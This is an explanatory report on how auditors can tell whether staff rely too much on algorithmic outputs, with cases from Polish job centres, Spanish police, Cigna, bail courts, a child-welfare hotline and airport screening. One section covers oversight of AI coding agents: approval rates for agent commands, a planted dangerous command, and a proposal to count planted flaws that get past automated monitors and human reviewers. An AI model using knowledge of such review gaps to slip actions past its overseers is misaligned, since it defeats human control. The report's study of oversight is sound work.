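From 2014, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. A counsellor interviewed the person, entered the answers and received a profile to accept or change. Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures from 2015 reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a figure of just under 1 in 100.

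Some counsellors probably deferred to the computer, but the software also made changing a profile harder than accepting it. Counsellors had to type a justification for each change, which the ministry could inspect, and an on-screen message warned that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider the results in detail and feared repercussions if someone later questioned a decision. Counsellors therefore had good reasons to accept profiles they disagreed with. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, so the low override rate is poor evidence that counsellors trusted the profiles.

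Counsellors could also shape the profile before it appeared. The software answered eight of the 24 questions from existing records, and the counsellor answered the other 16 by choosing from lists that the unemployed person could not see. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless client whose only problem was the lack of an address. A counsellor who had already decided which profile someone should have could choose answers that were likely to produce it. The log would then show that the counsellor accepted the software's profile, even though the profile reflected the counsellor's own earlier decision.

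The average also hides differences between counsellors. In all, 49.3% had changed a profile at least once. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. If every counsellor had profiled that many people and been equally willing to change the results, about 26% would have made no changes by chance. The actual figure was 51%. Uneven caseloads could explain part of the gap, but some counsellors were probably much more willing to intervene than others.

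The quality of the profiles also cannot explain why staff accepted nearly all of them. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) argue in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards because it used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided what data the system could use. The government withdrew the system in 2019.

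Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk to women who report gender-based violence, and the protection a woman receives depends on her score. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that Eticas decided to carry out in 2021, found that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. According to a passage of the findings held by the AI Incident Database, officers raised the score in 5% of cases, and did so less often when they felt overworked. Together, these figures imply that officers almost never lowered a score. An override log like this could therefore show auditors something about how officers respond to scores that are too low, but almost nothing about their response to scores that are too high.

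Spain's interior ministry rejected the audit's conclusions, telling elDiario.es that they rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments since 2007. Eticas accepts that its sample was not representative, but the ministry had turned down its offers of a free internal audit, which could have settled the matter. Police were still using VioGén in August 2024, when The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had released no comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness.

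### Why agreement is not reliance

An override log records only whether the caseworker and the AI agreed, not why, and the Polish figures show how much this matters. Suppose counsellors never changed a profile that they would have chosen themselves. Then:

share of decisions changed by the output = share where the counsellor alone would have chosen differently − share overridden

An override rate of 0.58% is consistent with very different levels of reliance. If counsellors working alone would have chosen a different profile for 20% of people, they accepted the system's profile in 97% of those cases, and the output changed 19.42% of all decisions. If they would have chosen differently for only 1% of people, they accepted the system's profile in 42% of those cases, and the output changed 0.42% of all decisions. To know which was true, the ministry would have needed to know what counsellors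 thought before they saw the profile.

A higher override rate is no easier to interpret, since caseworkers B and C had the same rate but very different results. Checking their overrides would reveal the difference, because 60 of B's 105 were right (57%) and only 15 of C's (14%). But it would miss the wrong outputs they accepted, which account for nearly half of each caseworker's errors.

Written reasons for overrides can help if they are specific. An auditor can check "the payslips show a lower income than the system used" against the payslips, but can't do much with "professional judgement". If a caseworker gives the same reason fifty times, they may be clicking the first option on a menu, or the model may have made the same mistake fifty times. Under older guidance from bank supervisors, overrides were used to look for that kind of model fault. In most systems, staff don't have to give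 a reason when they accept an output, so the records have the least information about the decisions where over-reliance would occur.

### Time on a case

The best-known figure for review time comes from Cigna, a large US health insurer. Its PxDx system compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and flagged any mismatch. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at that average.

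Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. If the documents are accurate, though, nobody could have read a patient's record in the time they show.

Even so, an auditor can learn little from the figure about any one doctor's attitude to the software. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches, and one described submitting 50 in ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. If so, the company had designed the process without a review, and an auditor would be wrong to blame a particular doctor for the speed. Speed also doesn't prove that a denial was wrong. Muney argued that the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

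Short handling times can also reflect targets. According to a later ProPublica story republished by PNHP, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes for a prior authorisation, in which a doctor decides before treatment whether the insurer will cover it. Medical directors complained that this was too little time to do the work well. A doctor who finishes in four minutes may be hurrying to meet the target without particularly trusting any output on the screen.

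In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), patients bringing a proposed class action over PxDx allege that Cigna's doctors used the algorithm to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The case continued with two others. They and Cigna were still taking evidence from witnesses in August 2026, and a trial was scheduled for November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The filing covers only the timetable and does not show whether Cigna still uses PxDx.

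In Poland, 69% of profiling interviews in 2015 lasted four minutes or less. That left at most 15 seconds on average for each of the counsellor's 16 questions, several of which were open-ended. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors probably did not ask some of them. The length of an interview does not show whether a counsellor who skipped a question already knew the client's answer or only assumed they did.

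A long time spent on a case is just as ambiguous, because the caseworker may have studied the evidence or left the file open while answering the phone.

### Files opened, order of viewing and edits

An unopened file is stronger evidence of unchecked reliance on the AI output than a short review time, since nobody can weigh a document they have not seen. The auditor still has to rule out that the caseworker read a paper copy, discussed the case with a colleague or opened the file the day before under a different task number. An opened file is weaker evidence that the caseworker checked the output, because people can open a document without reading it.

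The order in which staff view the evidence and the AI's recommendation can show whether they had a chance to form their own opinion. Suppose one caseworker spends ten minutes on the evidence, then opens the recommendation and accepts it. Another opens the recommendation first, glances at the evidence and also accepts. The second caseworker looks more dependent on the AI, but may have used the recommendation to decide which files needed the most time, which is a sensible way to manage a queue. Some systems also display the score on the opening screen, so everyone's log has the same order. In Poland, counsellors met the person before seeing the profile, so they could form an opinion first. However, nobody recorded those opinions, so auditors cannot tell from the order whether the profile changed anyone's mind.

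When AI drafts text for staff, an auditor can compare the draft with the final version, although the amount of editing is a poor guide to how important the edits were. An unchanged draft may have been accurate, or the member of staff may not have read it. If a clinician copies a draft into the patient's record and corrects it there, the AI tool's log will show no edits. Auditors cannot make this comparison if the organisation cannot tell which notes began as AI drafts, as at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

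### What software developers' records add

Software companies keep unusually detailed logs. Developers who check an AI's work before it takes effect have a task similar to that of frontline staff, although they do not decide individual people's cases.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The higher rejection rate for plans is some support for this, but users can reject a plan for many reasons that do not apply to a routine command. If 99% of commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so a rate of 97% could even mean that users rejected too many.

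The 97% also leaves out commands that ran without a permission request, because users who approve commands in advance make no individual decisions to count. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about a type of command.

To find out what the approvals meant, Anthropic replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These results support Anthropic's reading of the 97%, though testers with no project of their own at stake may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review worked badly.

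*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and colleagues normally review it before someone merges it into the main version. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen to 44.3, from 21.2 in early 2025, and the load on each reviewer had also roughly doubled.

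| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading. But a reviewer may also approve without comment after reading the code and finding nothing wrong. By the end of the study, most pull requests also had an AI review, so a reviewer who approved one quickly may have relied more on that review than on their own reading of the code.

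The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that reviewers were still checking properly. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and with fewer people reading the code, some faults may take longer to find.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the rest to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 organisations. AI-written pull requests were less likely to have a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. This suggests that most of the gap came from a few prolific contributors whose work received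 little review, rather than from reviewers generally letting AI-written code through unreviewed.

Timing data from software is also inconsistent. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests written by AI agents merged faster than human ones on average, possibly because they were narrower in scope, although those from four of the five agents attracted more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source contributions by people working with AI closed fastest of all, mostly without an explicit review. These times include waiting, so a pull request that sits in a queue for three days and then gets a ten-second glance has a long review time.

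### The fields that would settle it

A few extra fields would allow an auditor to distinguish reliance from agreement.

| Field | What an auditor can learn from it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before the output appears | Whether the person changed their decision after seeing the output | It takes staff time, and long use of the system may already have shaped the answer |
| Exact output shown, with the model version and time | What the person was responding to | The organisation has to keep every version, including drafts that staff regenerate |
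| Final decision and the person's name, for acceptances as well as overrides | How often each person follows the output | It creates a detailed record of individual staff |
| Later verified answer, and how someone established it | Whether following the output was right | It may arrive late or never |

An auditor can use the first three fields to calculate how often a person switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. With the fourth, the auditor can also calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the two ratios that separate good changes of mind from bad ones.

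The software could ask staff to record a first answer in a random 5% of cases instead of every case. A caseworker with 1,000 cases would then record 50. If the caseworker initially disagreed with the AI in a fifth of those, the auditor would have ten disagreements to examine. Ten are too few to judge one person fairly, but an office of 40 such caseworkers would supply 400, enough for a useful average.

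The version field matters because a system can change while its name stays the same. The records in the study by He and colleagues did not show which model each developer had used, so the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of growing experience with the tools. An auditor would have the same difficulty with a caseworker whose override rate halved over a year, because the caseworker may have stopped checking the outputs or the outputs may have improved.

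Verified answers are the hardest to obtain. In one of the Cigna cases, a Cigna doctor denied payment for a patient's vitamin D test and another upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor found that it had been medically necessary. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. An organisation that waits for appeals will therefore not learn the right answer in most cases. It could instead ask an experienced colleague to decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the output or the original decision.

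The Polish system also shows that a log can change the behaviour it records. Counsellors had to give an explanation only when they departed from the output, which made accepting it easier. An organisation can reduce this effect by also asking for a short reason in a random sample of acceptances.

### When acceptance alone justifies a closer look

Even without these fields, a very high acceptance rate can be informative if the organisation knows roughly how often the system is wrong. The number of wrong outputs a person accepted is at least the number they received minus their total overrides. Suppose validation shows that 10% of outputs are wrong, and a caseworker overrides 20 of 1,000. Even if all 20 overrides were right, the caseworker accepted about 80 wrong outputs. They might have made the same mistakes without the AI, so this does not prove that the outputs caused them. But about 80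 people received a wrong decision after a review meant to prevent it, so auditors have good reason to examine the caseworker's files.

The calculation assumes that the caseworker received a typical mix of cases. A caseworker who handles only simple renewals may see far fewer wrong outputs than the validation report suggests, and may be right to accept almost every output.

Very short decision times can show that staff did not review a case. A caseworker who decides in four seconds, without having opened the forty-page file before, has not reviewed it, even if the decision was right. This matters wherever the law or the organisation's own rules require a review. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to meet the state's requirements. Long times do not prove that a review took place, and if managers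 start to discipline people for speed, staff can leave files open for longer.

Before examining an individual's cases, the auditor should compare that person with colleagues who have the same queue, targets and software. If everyone is equally fast, the most likely cause is the target or the design of the process. If one person decides in a tenth of the time the others take, the auditor has reason to pull that person's files and ask how they work.

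## Comparing decision-makers by the results of their decisions

Logs can show that a caseworker decides unusually fast or overrides the AI unusually often, but not whether the decisions are good. Auditors can sometimes assess this by comparing the outcomes of different caseworkers' decisions. The comparison is fair only if the caseworkers handle similar cases, which is unlikely where managers give the hardest cases to the most experienced staff.

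Some workplaces allocate cases by rota or queue. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment because nobody deliberately randomises the cases, but who gets each one depends on something unrelated to it, such as who was on duty when it arrived. Courts often assign bail cases this way, so economists have used these cases to study how individual judges depart from algorithmic recommendations.

### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

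*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges' decisions on whether to release defendants before trial in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judge sees a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores, one for failing to appear in court and one for being arrested again. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

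The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants whom it recommended releasing and released 54% of those whom it recommended detaining. The recommendations still influenced their decisions, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detain.

Angelova and colleagues checked that judges had comparable caseloads before comparing them. The court runs day and night, and people arrested on a Saturday night may differ from those arrested on a Tuesday morning, so the researchers compared judges within the same shifts and periods. Within those groups, defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges. An auditor in a benefits office could compare claimants' ages, claim types and amounts across caseworkers in the same way. The auditor should also ask how cases are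 allocated in practice, because staff who can skip or swap awkward files may end up with caseloads that differ in unrecorded ways.

A judge who releases more defendants will usually see more misconduct, meaning missed court dates or arrests for new crimes before the case ends. This may reflect a preference for leniency rather than poor judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with those it rated lowest risk.

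### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 people. A researcher ranks all 1,000 by risk score and identifies the 800 the algorithm would have released.

| Group | People | Committed misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released, algorithm would too | 700 | 84 |
| Judge released, algorithm would not | 100 | 36 |
| Judge detained, algorithm would release | 100 | Unknown |
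| Judge detained, algorithm would too | 100 | Unknown, but not needed |

The judge's misconduct rate is 120 out of 800, or 15%. The algorithm's rate depends on the 100 people in the third row, who were detained, so nobody observed what they would have done if released. If none of them would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate would be 10.5%. If all of them would have, it would be 23%, so the judge could be better or worse than the algorithm. In the real study, best-case and worst-case assumptions about the missing outcomes gave a range of 0% to 98% for the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm.

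Other judges' decisions can supply the missing information. Suppose a lenient colleague released everyone among the lowest-scored 80% of her defendants, and 13% of them committed misconduct. Because the rota makes the two caseloads similar, the rate should also be about 13%, or 104 people, if the original judge had followed the algorithm. About 20 of the 100 people in the third row, whom only the algorithm would have released, would then have committed misconduct, compared with 36 of the 100 whom only the judge released. The judge's departures from the algorithm therefore added about 16 cases of misconduct.

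Often no judge releases everyone below a given score, so researchers have to extrapolate the misconduct rate at full release. If judges who release 85%, 90% and 95% of these defendants see misconduct rates of 11.5%, 12% and 12.5%, a straight line through these points reaches 13% at full release. Angelova and colleagues drew lines like this for a series of risk scores and used them to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

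### What the comparison found

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the usual rate. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The version of the study that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 gives the same 90% and 10%.

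These are shares of judges, not of overrides, and many individual overrides by the weaker judges will have been right. A judge who accepted every recommendation, as Caseworker A did, would have done better than most colleagues.

The differences between judges lasted, which luck alone would not explain. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge predicted from the earlier cases to be one point worse than the algorithm was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later ones.

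Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from elsewhere. In Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study of hiring, managers who often overrode an algorithm ended up with worse recruits. In work by Abaluck and colleagues on treatment guidelines for an irregular heartbeat, many physicians' decisions were no better than random.

### What set the better judges apart

The better judges did not override the algorithm more or less often than the others. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation, having a law degree and having been a prosecutor did not predict performance either. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this result calls for caution. With eight traits tested, the chance that at least one would look significant by luck is roughly one in three. The better group was also broad, since it included every judge whose estimated probability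 of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

The more useful evidence is how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. Judges in this court usually decide from the written report before the hearing, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew. Angelova and colleagues built a model to predict the decisions of the better and weaker judges from the facts that the algorithm also used. The two groups' predicted decisions would have produced almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges' actual decisions had better results than the predicted ones, and the weaker judges' had worse results, which suggests that both groups used the extra information but only the better judges used it well.

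For example, after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate barely changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

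If an auditor found the same pattern among caseworkers, the organisation could teach them which facts outside the score are worth acting on.

### When the assumptions fail

The estimates depend on the extrapolation. In the earlier example, the judges who release 95% of low-scored defendants see a misconduct rate of 12.5%, and the straight line implies a rate of 22.5% among the last 5%. If the rate among the last 5% were instead 62.5%, the algorithm's overall rate would be 15%, the same as the judge's. Angelova and colleagues tested this by extrapolating only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the best or worst case for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

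The extrapolation also leaves much uncertainty. It puts the misconduct rate at 14.7% if judges released everyone, which is lower than the 15.9% among the people they did release. Since judges released 83%, the rate among the people they detained would have been only about 9%. It would be surprising if judges detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, so the rate among detained people could be as high as 20%, and judges may have been better than random at choosing whom to detain.

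The method also assumes that judges try to minimise misconduct at their chosen release rate. A judge who cares mainly about preventing violence may accept more missed court dates, and would then look unskilled by this measure. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct and with misconduct weighted by its cost to society. On the weighted measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

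A harder problem is that judges can affect what happens after release. The better judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. If these conditions prevent misconduct, some of the better judges' apparent skill at predicting risk may be skill at managing it. Managing risk is just as valuable to the public, but it is weaker evidence of how well the judges assessed the algorithm's recommendations.

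### Showing the score in half the cases

The bail study shows whether departures from the algorithm helped, but not what the judges would have decided without it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, addressed this by giving judges the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases. The assessment scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which does not.

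Imai and colleagues first analysed the trial by classifying people according to how they would behave under each possible decision, which required extra assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later used a framework that considered only how people would behave on a signature bond. The paper was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

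Their method avoids extrapolation when comparing judges with and without the score. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 people and judges give 750 of them a signature bond. Without the score, 600 of the 750 behave and 150 misbehave. With it, 610 behave and 140 misbehave. Nobody knows how many of those on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random allocation means that both halves should contain about the same number of people who would behave on one. Judges with the score give a signature bond to 10 more of these people, so they impose cash bail unnecessarily on 10 fewer. They also give a signature bond to 10 fewer people who misbehave. In total they make 20 fewer mistakes, whatever the unknown number is.

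The real trial found no such improvement. Across 1,891 cases, the score made no significant difference to the rate of mistaken decisions. It did affect what judges decided:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the algorithm recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond when the algorithm recommended it | 85% | 89% |
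| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who saw the score agreed with it three-quarters of the time, but most of that agreement would have happened anyway. The score increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. An auditor who looked at the overall rate of cash bail would have missed this effect, because changes towards and away from cash bail nearly cancelled out. The result fits the wider evidence. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The effect may be larger in close cases, where *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%.

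Following the assessment in every case would have produced more mistakes than the judges made when predicting missed court dates or violent crime. The algorithm beat most judges in the bail study, but that study made a different comparison. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to each judge's release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues used the recommendations unchanged. Those recommendations called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judges. A harsher rule imposes cash bail on more people who would have behaved, even if it ranks risk well. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used interim data and present their results as an illustration of their method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) is the final report to the county.

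An organisation could apply the same design to one caseworker by hiding the output in a random half of their cases and comparing how often their decisions match it in each half. This measures reliance without asking the caseworker for an answer before they see the output. However, a caseworker who sees the output in some cases may learn its logic and apply it in the others, which would make the output's influence look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) discusses this kind of interference between cases and notes that few studies of algorithms have randomised by decision-maker. Doing so would reduce the interference, but the auditor could no longer compare the same caseworker's decisions with and without the output.

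### A fault in a child-welfare hotline

Sometimes a system fault makes it possible to test how staff respond to wrong outputs. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's estimated risk of removal from home reached 18, the system labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong values into the model, often zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

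De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those wrongly labelled mandatory because of the fault. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

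Workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. They had heard the call and could open the family's records, so even a worker who ignored the score would have investigated the more serious cases more often. But the score seems to have influenced their judgement without replacing it. After the tool was introduced, workers investigated 71% of the cases that a correct score would have labelled mandatory, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

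Even a correctly calculated score is only the model's estimate and can be wrong. As a further check, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at whether social workers offered services after investigating. In the same 11 to 15 range, they offered services in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the hotline workers' choices, but only for the families that social workers investigated, because nobody knows what they would have found in the rest.

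De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers still had the original records and had learned the job before the score existed. They ask whether people hired later would do as well. The study reports results for the workers as a group, so the results do not show whether a few people followed the wrong scores much more than others did.

### When an organisation could do this

To compare staff by the results of their decisions, an organisation needs cases that reach them more or less at random. A shared queue may be enough if staff must take the next file. If specialist teams handle different claims, an auditor can compare people within a team but not across teams.

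Auditors also need to learn outcomes while they are still useful. A lender learns within a year or two whether a borrower repays. It could also grant a small random sample of the loans that officers would refuse, and accept some losses to find out whether those borrowers repay. A court could not ethically release dangerous defendants for the same purpose, and a benefits office might prefer to have an experienced colleague investigate a sample of refusals.

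People's reliance on an algorithm may change while the auditor waits for results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct rates hardly changed. An audit covering only those weeks would have misrepresented how much these judges usually relied on the algorithm.

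Everyone also has to agree on what a good outcome is. Bail is unusually simple because the law requires these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A sentencing judge may also weigh other aims, and a hotline worker has to consider how many investigations the county can afford. If an organisation measures only fraud prevented, a caseworker who refuses honest claimants may rank highest.

Finally, there must be enough cases for each decision-maker. The 62 bail judges had about 610 cases each, yet Angelova and colleagues still considered the individual estimates generally too imprecise to show how any one judge performed. They could estimate how many judges did worse than the algorithm, but could not reliably identify which ones. An organisation with similar numbers could learn whether its staff's overrides help overall, and perhaps choose whose files to read first, but it should not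 discipline anyone based on their ranking.

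## Planted cases and the number needed to judge one person

Researchers who assessed the bail judges had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. An auditor can avoid this problem by planting cases with known right answers in live work to see how staff respond. Staff handle these planted cases in their usual queue, under the usual pressure, without knowing that they are tests.

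### How airports test their screeners

The best-established example is airport security, where screeners inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags. Many airports test screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a stored image of a prohibited item, such as a gun or bomb, to the image of a real bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

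The software planted randomly chosen items at random positions in about 2.9% of the images. Screeners who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button, and a message immediately showed whether it was planted. If it was, they inspected the image again with the item removed. If not, staff searched the bag or tested it for explosives. The software recorded each planted item as detected or missed, and the screener's hit rate is the share detected.

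At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022). In the US, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires its airport directors to check screeners' scores every month and send low scorers for training (GAO, *Aviation Security*, 2016).

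The scores give some indication of how well screeners find real items. Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. For a screener whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation above average, the figure would be about 85%. But screeners detected more of the planted items than of the real ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

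Some planted images are too easy to recognise as artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600, and the screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images where the software had added the item to a tray of loose belongings, but in only 8% of those where it had added the item to a bag. Screeners who learn to spot artificial images could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

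Secrecy is also hard to maintain. TSA runs its own covert tests, and in 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in those run by local staff. TSA officials told GAO that local teams had trouble keeping tests secret, and several airports struggled to find people the screeners would not recognise. In a benefits office, one caseworker who mentions an odd claim to colleagues could spoil the test for them.

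Even a simple scoring system can have missing data. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no planted-image results for the 2013 fiscal year. TSA blamed software that did not work on new X-ray machines, and older machines that could not send results automatically. GAO has since marked its recommendation on complete data as implemented.

The scores also leave out false alarms. The airport's software counted how often screeners rejected ordinary bags, but only as a total that included bags rejected for reasons such as too much liquid.

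The X-ray machines in this study had no automated explosive detection, so the screeners searched unaided and their scores measure how well people find weapons. To measure reliance, an auditor has to plant an AI output as well as a case.

### Planting a wrong output

An insurer could start with a closed claim that the AI got wrong and an independent reviewer later corrected. The auditor changes the names and dates, attaches the AI's original output and puts the claim in a frontline reviewer's queue. A content platform could do the same with a post that senior moderators have already judged, provided the platform's rules haven't changed since.

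Real errors from the system's past are better test material than invented ones, which may be much more obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent doing programming tasks. Some of its work failed visibly, and some contained silent defects. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the silent defects, and they tended to run generic checks that could not have exposed them. An auditor who tested these people only on visible failures would have learned little about how they handled silent defects.

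However, claimants are much more likely to appeal against a wrongful refusal than a wrongful payment, so a set of planted cases drawn from appeals would contain few wrongful payments. The auditor would have to find those elsewhere, perhaps among claims that investigators later found to be fraudulent.

An auditor can separate reliance on a planted output from independent mistakes by randomly assigning reviewers to see the same claim with either the wrong output or no output. If reviewers decide 80% of these claims correctly without an output and 60% with a wrong one, the wrong output lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points. This difference directly measures over-reliance, and reviewers don't have to record an answer before seeing the output.

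Planted outputs have already been used outside casework. The dangerous command that Anthropic showed to paid testers was one, but each tester saw it only once, so the result describes them only as a group. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers measure how many planted flaws get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. That would show how well the whole process works, but the result could look good even if the reviewers were weak. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 flaws and the reviewers catch two of the other ten, only 8% get through, although the reviewers missed 80% of the flaws that reached them.

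### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find a target in a series of images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

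One explanation is that people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Another is that someone who has answered "no" dozens of times in a row may do so again out of habit, without thinking. Both could apply to a caseworker using a system that is 99% accurate, because they accept, on average, 99 correct outputs for every wrong one they receive.

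Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory.

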